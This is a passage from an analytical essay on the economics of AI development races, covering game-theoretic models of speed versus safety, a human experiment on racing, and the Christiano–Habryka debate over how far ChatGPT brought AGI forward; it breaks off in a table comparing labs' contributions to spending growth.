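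Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cost is ε/n, because the team would have won one time in n anyway and its AI is now more dangerous. The gain and the cost balance at

s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this is above 1. When there are more teams, each wins less often, so it less often suffers from its own lack of caution. The advantage it gets from cutting corners stays the same.

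Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

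More information can also increase the danger. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team knows how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. If e is 1 and the leading team is ahead of the second by 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that information can also reduce the danger, because teams may compete less if they discover that they are far apart. The harmful case seems closer to AI today, since the leading labs are often within one release of each other.

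These teams choose how careful to be, but the model has no calendar. It can't tell us how much sooner a race would finish.

### How much delay a racing lab will accept

Gan studies speed directly. His model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their compute to spend on making models more capable, and keep that share fixed throughout. Each lab spends another 5% on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

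Slower development gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also keeps the world exposed to each dangerous model for longer. Whether slowing down reduces the risk depends on which effect is larger.

Gan measures risk as a cumulative hazard, H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). He defines the "value of a month", V, as the reduction in H when all the labs take one more month. If the probability of catastrophe is 75%, a V of 8.3% means the extra month raises the chance of survival from 25% to about 27%. In his main scenario, V is high when labs race and falls as they slow down.

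A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The right-hand side is the lab's "hurdle". The symbols are:

- N is the number of labs, here 3.
- r is the discount rate, the cost of waiting a month for the same money, here 0.25%.
- κ (kappa) is how much the prize depends on arriving early. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan uses 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5.
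- π is the prize's share of the labs' total value at the end, here 0.5.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose each lab will be worth $100 billion if there is no catastrophe, and the winner will get another $300 billion.

1. With three equal labs, each expects $100 billion plus a third of the prize, or $200 billion.
2. If one lab arrives a month later than its rivals, its chance of winning falls by about κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.7 percentage points. That costs it $5 billion, or 2.5% of what it expected.
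3. Waiting costs another 0.25% through discounting, so the total cost is 2.75%.
4. The lab's delay makes only its own models safer, and they account for a third of the industry's hazard. The benefit to the lab is therefore V/3.
5. The lab accepts the delay if V/3 is at least 2.75%, which means that V must be at least 8.25%, or about 8.3%.

For any number of labs N, the condition in step 5 is V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle.

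Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the 8.3%. The hazard externality, which is the danger a lab's speed creates for others and the lab ignores in its decision, adds 0.50 points. The other 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize. This part is business stealing, because a lab can only raise its chance of winning by lowering its rivals' chances.

Under a common rule, all three labs slow down together. Each still has a one-in-three chance of the prize, and their joint decision takes all of the hazard into account. They therefore accept another month whenever V is at least 0.25%, a hurdle 33 times lower than the one each lab has when racing. The results are:

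| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule is close to a ban on capability research, since it cuts the research share more than 800-fold. The takeoff still ends after 69 months because compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so a slow lab reaches each later stage with far more chips. The labs choose this rule to maximise their own joint value. Gan leaves out what customers lose by waiting and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so the best rule for society could be slower or faster.

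The contest explains only part of the difference between 75% and 6%. If Gan removes it first, the risk falls to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If he first makes each lab count all the hazard from its own research, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39%. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. The contest and the uncounted hazard reinforce each other because a lab that counts only a third of its hazard is willing to take three times as much risk for the same gain.

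Safety spending reduces risk much less when labs are racing. If every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, the maximum then possible. The risk would fall to 54%, or to 4% if a common rule on research speed also applied. An agreement that covers only safety controls, like the White House accord of September 2026, therefore leaves labs with nearly the same reason to hurry.

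### More labs, shared findings and one lab slowing down

Adding a lab raises the hurdle in two ways. Each lab counts a smaller part of the industry's hazard, and each has one more rival to take the prize from. With the other values unchanged, Gan finds:

| Number of labs | Hurdle per month | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
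| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 months | 81% |

This comparison assumes that each lab has the same compute no matter how many labs there are, but that a fixed amount of danger is divided among them. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, the contest part of the hurdle is largest with three labs, and labs may spend a smaller share on research as more enter. Total risk still rises as the number of labs goes from one to five in every case Gan calculates.

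Gan finds the opposite under open source, where every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so speed doesn't help it win the prize. Each lab's work also advances every other lab, so a lab that speeds up brings forward the whole industry's arrival and adds to the whole industry's hazard in the same proportion. The lab therefore weighs earlier arrival against added hazard as it would under a common rule, and the hurdle drops to 0.25%.

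In practice, labs keep some of their research secret and publish the rest late, which gives them a head start. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out. He also assumes the number of labs is fixed, but open models make it cheaper to start a new one. Openness could therefore weaken the contest among existing labs and still bring in competitors who don't share their own findings.

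When only one lab slows down, most of the benefit disappears:

| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe probability if one lab slows | Catastrophe probability if all do | Part of the common rule's benefit that one lab achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the first row, the risk falls by 18 percentage points. Under the hazard formula, it would still have fallen by about 14 points if the rivals had stayed at 50%, because one of three dangerous projects had nearly stopped. Only the other four points come from the rivals slowing down.

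Rivals may not slow down when one lab does. Gan finds that they slow down in response to a small amount of restraint only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what a lab is worth without it, where N is the number of labs. With three labs, the threshold is three times, which is exactly the ratio in the main scenario. If the prize were smaller, rivals would speed up slightly.

### How much the numbers depend on the scenario

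The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from Gan's model. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on research, and sets κ to produce that share. He therefore gets the contest's 7.5 points by subtracting discounting and the hazard externality from the 8.3%. If real labs hurry for another reason, such as believing that the danger is small, the 7.5 points would include that effect too.

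These results depend heavily on the assumed level of danger. When Gan sets the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, the racing hurdle is 1.7% a month, about seven times the common rule's instead of 33 times. The common rule lowers the risk by 21 points instead of 69, and the contest explains 44% of that reduction on average. Below about 12%, no value of κ fits. At 10%, discounting and the hazard externality alone would push labs past the 50% research share, so they would need no prize to race that hard. According to Gan, surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5–10%, though these aren't quite comparable with his figure, which applies only if a full-speed takeoff happens.

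The case for delay also depends on what safety researchers learn in the extra time. Gan takes another judgement from the AI Futures Project's example, that strict safety regulation would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and applies it to a 12-month pause. If safety research achieved nothing, going slower would increase the risk, because people would live with dangerous models for longer. The length of the takeoff matters less. If racing labs took 36 months instead of 18, the common rule would take 84 months instead of 69.

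The most important omission from Gan's model for race dynamics is investment. Compute grows at the same rate whether labs race or not, so a lab cannot respond to a rival by raising money or ordering more chips. It can only move chips away from its customers, and it loses nothing by doing so because the model leaves out customer revenue. A real lab that did this would lose sales to its rivals and have less money for its next data centre. Gan's results therefore cover how labs use the compute they have, but not how much one lab's move adds to total investment. If racing makes compute grow faster, the results understate how much racing shortens the takeoff.

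### When firms race even though winning is bad for them

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting the same total resources among more firms increases both speed and risk. Gan reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which each new lab brings extra compute. Both models take the number of firms as given, so neither explains how many will enter.

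Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, beyond a certain number of firms, firms race even when achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a negative expected value for them. A firm that stays out can still suffer from a disaster that another firm causes. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of bringing the winner 100 and a 60% chance of causing a disaster in which every firm loses 100. A firm that could decide for the whole industry would choose not to build it, because building it is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100, or −20. But if a rival is certain to build it anyway, staying out is worth −60, while entering with an even chance of winning is worth −40, provided that entry doesn't raise the risk.

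In this model, giving each firm more money always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. UChicago News' article on the research, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, explains that when there are few firms, more resources can also make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety.

According to the same account, if a company can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down as well. In Gan's model, rivals respond weakly when one firm slows down, and sometimes in the opposite direction. One likely reason for the difference is that Gan fixes safety spending, so a rival under less pressure can't move resources into safety.

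### When two firms can hold each other back

The labs in Gan's model choose their speed once, so they can't punish a rival that breaks a promise. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, and would end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α when it advances at full speed and shrink at rate β when its rival does.

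If the hazard λ is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, there are three cases:

- When λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms race.
- When λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep pace with safety.
- When λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace can last and permanent racing cannot.

Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits by 20% a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 12%, and safety advances at half the firms' full speed. Both firms race if the hazard is below 4% a year. Above 10%, a leading firm would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never did. Between 4% and 10%, both would be better off slowing to the pace of safety, but neither wants to do so alone. They can still both slow down if each expects that breaking the arrangement would make the other start racing immediately.

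Such threats work only if firms can see what their rivals are doing. If a firm can hide a new model for six months, it can build a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. In the middle range, pacing collapses if this delay is too long. An outside evaluator that reported on unreleased models would therefore make restraint easier to sustain.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop but never restart, and assumes that only new development is dangerous. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops and knows the other is rational, both stop once another step would add more danger than profit. If firms detect a stop slowly enough, racing until disaster also becomes an equilibrium. It becomes the only equilibrium if each firm strongly suspects that the other will never stop. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first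 make things worse, because each firm would rather wait until it sees the other stop.

Armstrong and colleagues find that information increases the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh mostly find the opposite. Armstrong's teams act once, so they can use information only to work out how much risk they need to take to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to check whether a rival is keeping a bargain.

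Some executives talk as if they were in the middle range. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said such an agreement was hard to enforce. Either of them would have had reason to say this even if his company intended to race, since supporting a pause that nobody expects doesn't require a company to slow down.

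### An experiment on falling behind

These models predict what rational firms would do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, each participant chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The participant who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied participants split it.

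Winners who had played Unsafe could lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of this was a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

The researchers preregistered two predictions, and the data supported neither. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices in the race. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64%.

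The game's rules partly explain why a 90% risk deterred so few people. Against a rival who always played Safe, a player could win by choosing Unsafe in just one of nine rounds. Doing so carried only a 10% chance of losing everything and earned about 99 units on average, compared with 59 if both players always chose Safe and tied.

The clearest result was that participants copied their opponents, though the researchers had not planned to test this. The odds of a participant playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times higher if the opponent had just done so. For someone who otherwise had a 50% chance of playing Unsafe, that would raise the chance to about 70%.

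The evidence that falling behind leads people to choose Unsafe is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both participants had played Safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it wasn't significant when the researchers left out participants' first choices (p = 0.113). After participants had played Unsafe themselves, the estimate reversed, and being ahead went with more Unsafe play. People usually fall behind when they play Safe and their opponent plays Unsafe. After a round like that, each step ahead lowered the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe by only about 7%, so falling further behind made little difference.

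The apparent copying may also not have been a response to the opponent, because each choice depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race. Participants were risking a few pounds of their own money, and an Unsafe choice could not destroy their opponent's earnings, so the experiment didn't test whether people ignore dangers to others.

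## How much one lab's move changes the overall pace

Models of racing compare an industry where every lab hurries with one where none does, so they don't show how much sooner advanced AI arrives because of one product launch. Calculating that requires estimates of how much investment the launch added, how long the increase lasted and how fast the field was growing anyway.

In early 2023, two people tried to estimate how much ChatGPT had changed the overall pace of AI development. Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and an algorithm trains the model to produce outputs they would rate highly. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work against the charge that it had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems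 closer. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, disagreed in the comments.

### The argument over ChatGPT

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited at least half of this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He doubted that anyone else would soon have done the same, since no other lab focused on capabilities had set up RLHF. He didn't count Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

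Christiano replied that ChatGPT made such an impression because people hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He said the gap between perception and ability "was going to get closed sooner or later", probably when GPT-4 came out. He thought a chatbot trained on good examples of dialogue, without RLHF, would have had a very similar effect, because the most important factor was that anyone could easily talk to it. He also expected that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have made something equally good anyway.

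Habryka was not persuaded by this example. Schulman was also motivated by safety, and Habryka thought Schulman would have avoided RLHF if Christiano had argued forcefully that it would help to commercialise AI. Any claim that someone is replaceable has the same problem, because a second researcher is a substitute only if they would still have done the work if the first had stayed away from it.

Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for its hostility to users. One outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its failure as evidence that a chatbot needed RLHF to be a viable product. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself more than older models without RLHF did. We can't conclude much from the example unless we know how Microsoft trained Sydney.

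The two men came closer to agreeing when they discussed total spending. Habryka put AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including what companies such as Google and Microsoft spent internally. An extra $10 billion is 2–5% of that, and Christiano said he was probably happy to agree with a figure like that. He guessed that a 2–5% rise would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. Taking everything into account, he thought OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks.

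Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. He thought a good part of the new money would go directly toward AGI, so he counted each new dollar as three to five dollars of ordinary AI investment. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made race dynamics much worse. A few days later, after analysts reported that ChatGPT had the fastest-growing user base of any consumer product, he raised his estimate of its impact by 50%.

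### Converting investment into weeks

Neither of them explained how he got from percentages to weeks, but a simple illustration gives similar answers. Suppose the inputs to AI research grow by a factor of G every year, and a launch permanently raises them by a fraction x. The field then reaches the level it would have had at time T a little earlier, at time T − Δ:

(1 + x) × G^(T − Δ) = G^T

Dividing both sides by G^(T − Δ) gives 1 + x = G^Δ, and therefore

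Δ = ln(1 + x) / ln(G)

If inputs double every year, a lasting rise of 2% brings later levels forward by 1.5 weeks, and a rise of 5% brings them forward by 3.7 weeks. Both are within Christiano's range. With Habryka's weights, the rise becomes 6% (three times 2%) to 25% (five times 5%), which brings later levels forward by 4.4 to 16.8 weeks. The middle of Habryka's range is about five times the middle of Christiano's, so the weights account for most of their disagreement.

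The formula can leave out diminishing returns to compute. If ten times as much compute adds only a few points to a test score, the extra money achieves less, but so does the field's normal growth. The two effects cancel when we measure the gain in time.

The growth rate does matter:

| Yearly growth in inputs | Lasting rise of 2–5% | Lasting rise of 6–25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold | 4.6–11.4 weeks | 13.6–52 weeks |
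| 1.5-fold | 2.5–6.3 weeks | 7.5–28.7 weeks |
| 2-fold | 1.5–3.7 weeks | 4.4–16.8 weeks |
| 3.3-fold | 0.9–2.1 weeks | 2.6–9.8 weeks |

A 5% rise is worth more weeks when the field grows slowly, because the field would take longer to grow 5% on its own. The last row is closest to the recent growth of computing. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold each year. At that speed, a 2–5% rise gives almost exactly the one or two weeks that Christiano guessed.

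80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (2025) argues that investment in computing and research can't keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. If AGI comes after that slowdown, the lower growth rates in the table are more relevant, but only if the 5% advantage lasts. It wouldn't last if, for example, growth slowed because the world couldn't build power stations any faster. A field that started 5% ahead would reach that limit slightly sooner, and after that it would have no more compute than it would have had without the head start.

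A temporary rise in spending speeds up progress much less than a lasting one. If spending doubles every year, the latest year accounts for half of everything the field has ever spent. Raising that year's spending by 5% raises the total by 2.5%, which puts the field 1.9 weeks ahead if progress depends on the total. If spending then returns to its old path, the extra money is 1.25% of the total after one year and 0.6% after two, when the field is only about three days ahead. This fits Christiano's guess of less than a week.

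A launch could also have a larger effect than the table shows if it makes the field grow faster. If inputs grew 2.1-fold a year instead of 2-fold, the field would reach the level originally projected for year five about 17 weeks early. Growth could speed up this way if labs reinvest their sales revenue or if AI systems help with AI research.

### Which dollars to count

Habryka had previously estimated that a dollar spent on AI applications does a tenth as much to hasten AGI as a dollar spent on AGI research, though he called this a random guess. But he had a sound reason to weight the money, because his $200–500 billion was meant to include spending by governments and by companies such as Tesla, and much of that has little to do with AGI.

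Another commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought the total was too high. The commenter calculated that a large technology company spending $50 billion a year on AI would employ about 55,000 people on it, assuming an average salary of $300,000 and twice as much spending on capital as on salaries. Such companies had only 100,000–200,000 staff each. The commenter guessed that the four largest would spend about $50 billion between them. The assumed ratio of capital to salaries may be too low for a business that buys so many chips, which would make the staff estimate too high.

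If only $100 billion of the total was relevant to AGI, an extra $10 billion spent entirely on AGI research would be a 10% rise, equal to about seven weeks of growth when inputs double every year. This is another way of making Habryka's correction, so someone who has already removed the irrelevant spending from the total shouldn't also multiply the new dollars by five.

### How far forward the money moved

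Christiano suggested that, because others might have made the same investment later, it is better to ask how many dollars moved and how far. This is pull-forward, and one way to measure it is

pull-forward = dollars moved × time moved

Suppose ChatGPT led investors to commit $10 billion in December that they would otherwise have committed in March. It would have moved $10 billion forward by 0.25 years, an effect of 2.5 billion dollar-years. If they would otherwise have waited four years, the effect would be 40 billion dollar-years, sixteen times as large, even though in both cases it would be true that the launch brought in $10 billion that December.

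Christiano's point about GPT-4 puts a rough upper limit on how much ChatGPT sped up the arrival of AGI. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have alerted investors just as well, the boom would have started about fifteen weeks later without ChatGPT. Even if that had delayed every later step by the same amount, AGI would have come only fifteen weeks later. Habryka's estimate of 8–16 weeks is about half to all of that delay, so it holds only if most of the field's progress depended on the public noticing AI. Some of it clearly didn't. Before ChatGPT's release, for example, Microsoft was negotiating its investment in OpenAI, and OpenAI was working on GPT-4.

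The limit would be higher if GPT-4 had drawn less attention on its own. OpenAI might have offered it only to software developers, as it had with GPT-3, and then most people would not have tried it.

Participants in a 2023 LessWrong discussion debated how much the timing of product releases affects when AGI arrives. One guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, mainly because competition had led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. Another replied that it was a big leap to assume that an earlier product release would bring transformative AI forward by the same amount.

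Their disagreement depends on what investors respond to. If they respond to how capable the best public model is, ChatGPT's release date stopped mattering much once GPT-4 was out, because GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and useful without it. If money and talented people instead take a fixed time to arrive after the first excitement, an earlier start brings everything forward. The second participant thought the truth was somewhere in between. He also noted that a later ChatGPT would have delayed policymakers' interest in AI, which is a drawback for anyone who hopes regulation will slow the field down.

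Christiano thought that if a lab delayed progress, the field would later make up much of the lost time. If a lab holds back a useful product, people underestimate AI for longer, then increase their spending more abruptly when they learn what it can do. He expected this to cancel most of the benefit of having avoided RLHF. A move that put the field fifteen weeks ahead in 2023 might therefore bring AGI forward by only a few weeks.

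### When causes add up to more than the total

Christiano also objected to the $10 billion because many things affected AI investment, including OpenAI's existence, the invention of the transformer, Google's decision not to scale up its language models aggressively and Microsoft's willingness to invest. Together they could explain only 100% of the variance in AI investment, he wrote, "not 100000%". If Habryka gave every cause as much credit as he gave ChatGPT, the total would be far more than 100%.

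Later in the exchange, Christiano pointed out that this was too strict. When independent causes push a total up or down, their variances add up, and a variance is the square of the typical effect:

σ²(total) = σ²(cause 1) + σ²(cause 2) + …

In his own example, investment typically differs from what people expected by $100 billion. Measured in billions, the variance is 100², or 10,000. A cause with a typical effect of $10 billion has a variance of 10², or 100, which is only 1% of the total, so it would take a hundred such causes to make up the whole variance. Their effects would add up to $1,000 billion if they all went in the same direction, but some raise investment and others lower it, so they partly cancel.

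Fewer causes fit if they tend to occur together, as some of these did. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, for example, depended on OpenAI existing. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of causes, only 27 would fit instead of a hundred. The correction shows only that ChatGPT could have had an effect of $10 billion, not that it did.

Another commenter gave a different reason why individual effects can add up to more than the total. If two people start a successful company that neither would have started alone, each has a counterfactual effect equal to the company's whole value, so the two effects add up to twice that value.

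Suppose two labs are about to launch similar chatbots, and either launch would be enough to bring $10 billion into the field. The field misses out on that money only if both labs cancel. If just one cancels, the other still brings it in, so each lab's counterfactual effect is zero.

Giving each lab an equal share, or $5 billion, would avoid these odd sums, but *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* calls this "share of the total" view a mistake. On that view, if ten people together save ten lives, each gets credit for one. The essay argues that someone choosing between two actions should instead compare what would happen after each.

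That advice is right for one lab when its rivals' plans are fixed. In the example with two chatbots, though, each lab could correctly conclude that its own launch makes no difference, and both would launch. Labs considering an agreement should instead count the effect of all of them holding back, which is the full $10 billion. The counterfactual method gives both answers because a lab's own decision is a different choice from a joint one.

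### Bottlenecks

The conversion into weeks assumes that 5% more money buys 5% more of everything research needs. In the earlier chip shortage example, suppliers met only a tenth of an extra order with new production, and other buyers gave up the rest. If a launch leads labs to order 5% more chips under those conditions, the world gets 0.5% more. When inputs double every year, this brings the field forward by less than three days. The effect could be larger if the chips go to labs that use them for AGI research instead of labs that would have used them for something else.

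Skilled researchers may be harder to add than chips. Suppose half of progress comes from compute and half from researchers, and both normally double every year. Raising compute alone by 2–5% then brings progress forward by 0.7–1.8 weeks, half the earlier estimate. Christiano cited the importance of human capital as one reason his conversion was uncertain.

If money is the bottleneck, though, a launch that makes investors more willing to pay can have its full effect. Money was more plausibly the bottleneck for a small lab in 2019 than for a large one in late 2026, when Microsoft could not finish its data centres on time.

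### Why early moves may count for more

Ten billion dollars was 2–5% of Habryka's total for 2023, but it is 1.2% of the $828 billion that the five largest builders may spend in 2026. With computing capacity doubling every seven months, a lasting 1.2% rise would bring the field forward by less than four days. A launch would now have to add about $100 billion a year to bring it forward by five weeks. In a smaller field that spends $1 billion a year, an extra $50 million would raise spending by 5%.

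Early successes change investors' beliefs more than later ones do. When only a few teams are working on a method, another team may take years to find it.

Christiano thought his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, though not among the top ten. Even so, he guessed that he had accelerated progress by only a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

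The speedup from early work also has more time to shrink. If Christiano had never worked on RLHF, others would have had several years to develop it before it became commercially important. He also argued that losing a week mattered less in 2018 because few people were working to reduce the risks of AI. Losing a week when thousands of researchers are studying dangerous models would mean losing much more safety work.

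Some people on LessWrong go further and argue that early language models gave researchers more time for useful safety work, because much of the work done before them would have been a dead end. Suppose OpenAI brought the first good language models forward by three years and AGI by two. Researchers would then have one more year to study the right kind of system, even though AGI comes sooner. If OpenAI brought AGI forward by four years instead, they would have one year less. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

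### Whether a few labs moved the field by years

More recent estimates are mostly about whole labs, and some are far larger:

| What made the difference | Estimated effect | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Powerful AI a few days sooner | Christiano |
| ChatGPT's release | AGI 1–4 weeks sooner | Christiano |
| ChatGPT's release | AGI 8–16 weeks sooner | Habryka |
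| Anthropic's existence, as of 2023 | Advanced AI 3–5 months sooner | A LessWrong commenter |
| OpenAI's existence | A product like ChatGPT at least a few years sooner | A critic of Anthropic |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopping | AGI 5–10 years later | A LessWrong commenter |

These estimates don't necessarily contradict each other. A lab can matter far more than any one of its products, and if three labs stopped together, the labs best able to replace each one's work would be gone too. The estimate for OpenAI's existence also concerns when a chatbot appeared, and the arrival of AGI might have shifted by much less.

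The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a history of OpenAI, makes the best case that one lab sped up the field by years. In her account, other companies and investors did not invest heavily in scaling until ChatGPT showed that it would be profitable. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, Jeff Dean urged Google to pool its computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them two and a half years later. Meta's leaders also turned down researchers who wanted more resources for language models. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such a technology without clearly explaining what it would be good for.

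This is good evidence that large companies can know about a method for years without committing to it. But they were still working on language models during that time. GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into them, and before ChatGPT came out, Google had an internal chatbot and had trained PaLM, a larger model than GPT-3. So another company might have released a popular chatbot a year or two after OpenAI did, although Hao's account suggests this would have taken longer than the "few months" Pichai later mentioned.

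Turning the conversion around shows how much a delay of years would require. To bring the field forward by Δ years, inputs must rise by

x = G^Δ − 1

If inputs double every year, speeding up progress by two years requires a lasting fourfold increase in inputs, and five years requires a 32-fold increase. It is hard to believe that one demonstration raised total AI investment that much. It could more easily have done so for spending on large language models, which were a small part of the field in 2020. The claim that OpenAI sped up progress by years therefore depends on whether people would otherwise have spent the money on methods that worked less well.

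Reasoning models are a more recent test. One LessWrong commenter argues that many researchers were already trying to train models to reason step by step, but that others put vast resources into the idea only after OpenAI's o1. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. DeepSeek may already have been close to the same result, or it may have moved quickly because OpenAI had shown what was possible. We can't determine which from the four-month gap alone, because we would need to know when DeepSeek would have released R1 without o1.

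### What data could settle it

Investment totals on their own are too noisy to show how much one lab's launch changes investment. Habryka guessed that AI investment varies by about 50% between years, depending on the market and on which products succeed. To detect an average effect of 5%, with a standard error half the size of the effect, researchers would need (50 ÷ 2.5)², or 400, independent launches. For an effect of 2%, they would need 2,500. If they could forecast investment to within 5%, they would need only four launches to detect the 5% effect and 25 to detect the 2% effect.

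Companies' own plans would make such forecasts possible. A board paper from the week before a rival's launch might list how many chips the company meant to buy, when it would start training its next model and how much testing it had scheduled. A paper from a month later would show what had changed. Court cases have already made some such documents public, including Microsoft's emails about OpenAI, but they come from only a few companies, and lawyers chose them to win a case.

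Researchers could also compare companies that a launch threatens with similar companies that it doesn't. Suppose that after a new coding model comes out, firms that sell coding tools raise their planned compute by 12%, and firms that sell translation raise theirs by 9%. The three-point difference is a reasonable estimate of the effect of losing customers. It would miss any increase that both groups made because the launch excited investors, which could be the larger part of the launch's total effect.

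Accidental delays would help researchers measure how much one lab's launch affects the overall pace. If a power failure at a data centre delays a launch by two months, and rivals don't know about it in advance, researchers can check whether investors and rivals also change their plans two months later than expected. Most delays are less useful because labs often postpone a model when it turns out to be weak, and a weak model would have worried rivals less even if released on time.

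## Comparing race risk between labs of different size and growth

Nobody has yet collected data on how much each lab adds to the race, so people who argue about which lab adds most use what they can measure, usually spending or growth. The answer depends heavily on which measure they choose.

### How a small lab can supply most of the growth

Suppose Lab A spends $10 billion a year on AI and Lab B spends $1 billion. Over the next year, A increases its spending by 30%, to $13 billion, and B increases its spending by 900%, to $10 billion. B began with 9% of the total, but it supplied $9 billion of the $12 billion increase, or 75%. For any lab,

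share of the increase = w × g / G

where w is the lab's share of spending at the start, g is its growth rate and G is the growth rate of the total. For B, that is 0.091 × 9 / 1.09, or 0.75.

A critic of A can say that it still spends the most, and a critic of B can say that it supplied most of the growth. Both are right, but they are only adding up what each lab spent. To know how much difference B's growth made, we would need to know what A would have done if B had stayed at $1 billion:

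| If B had stayed at $1 billion | A would have spent | Total would have been | Effect of B's growth on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A would have kept the same plans | $13 billion | $14 billion | +$9 billion |
| A would have won most of the customers and investors that B attracted | $20 billion | $21 billion | +$2 billion |
| A would have felt less pressure to expand | $11 billion | $12 billion | +$11 billion |

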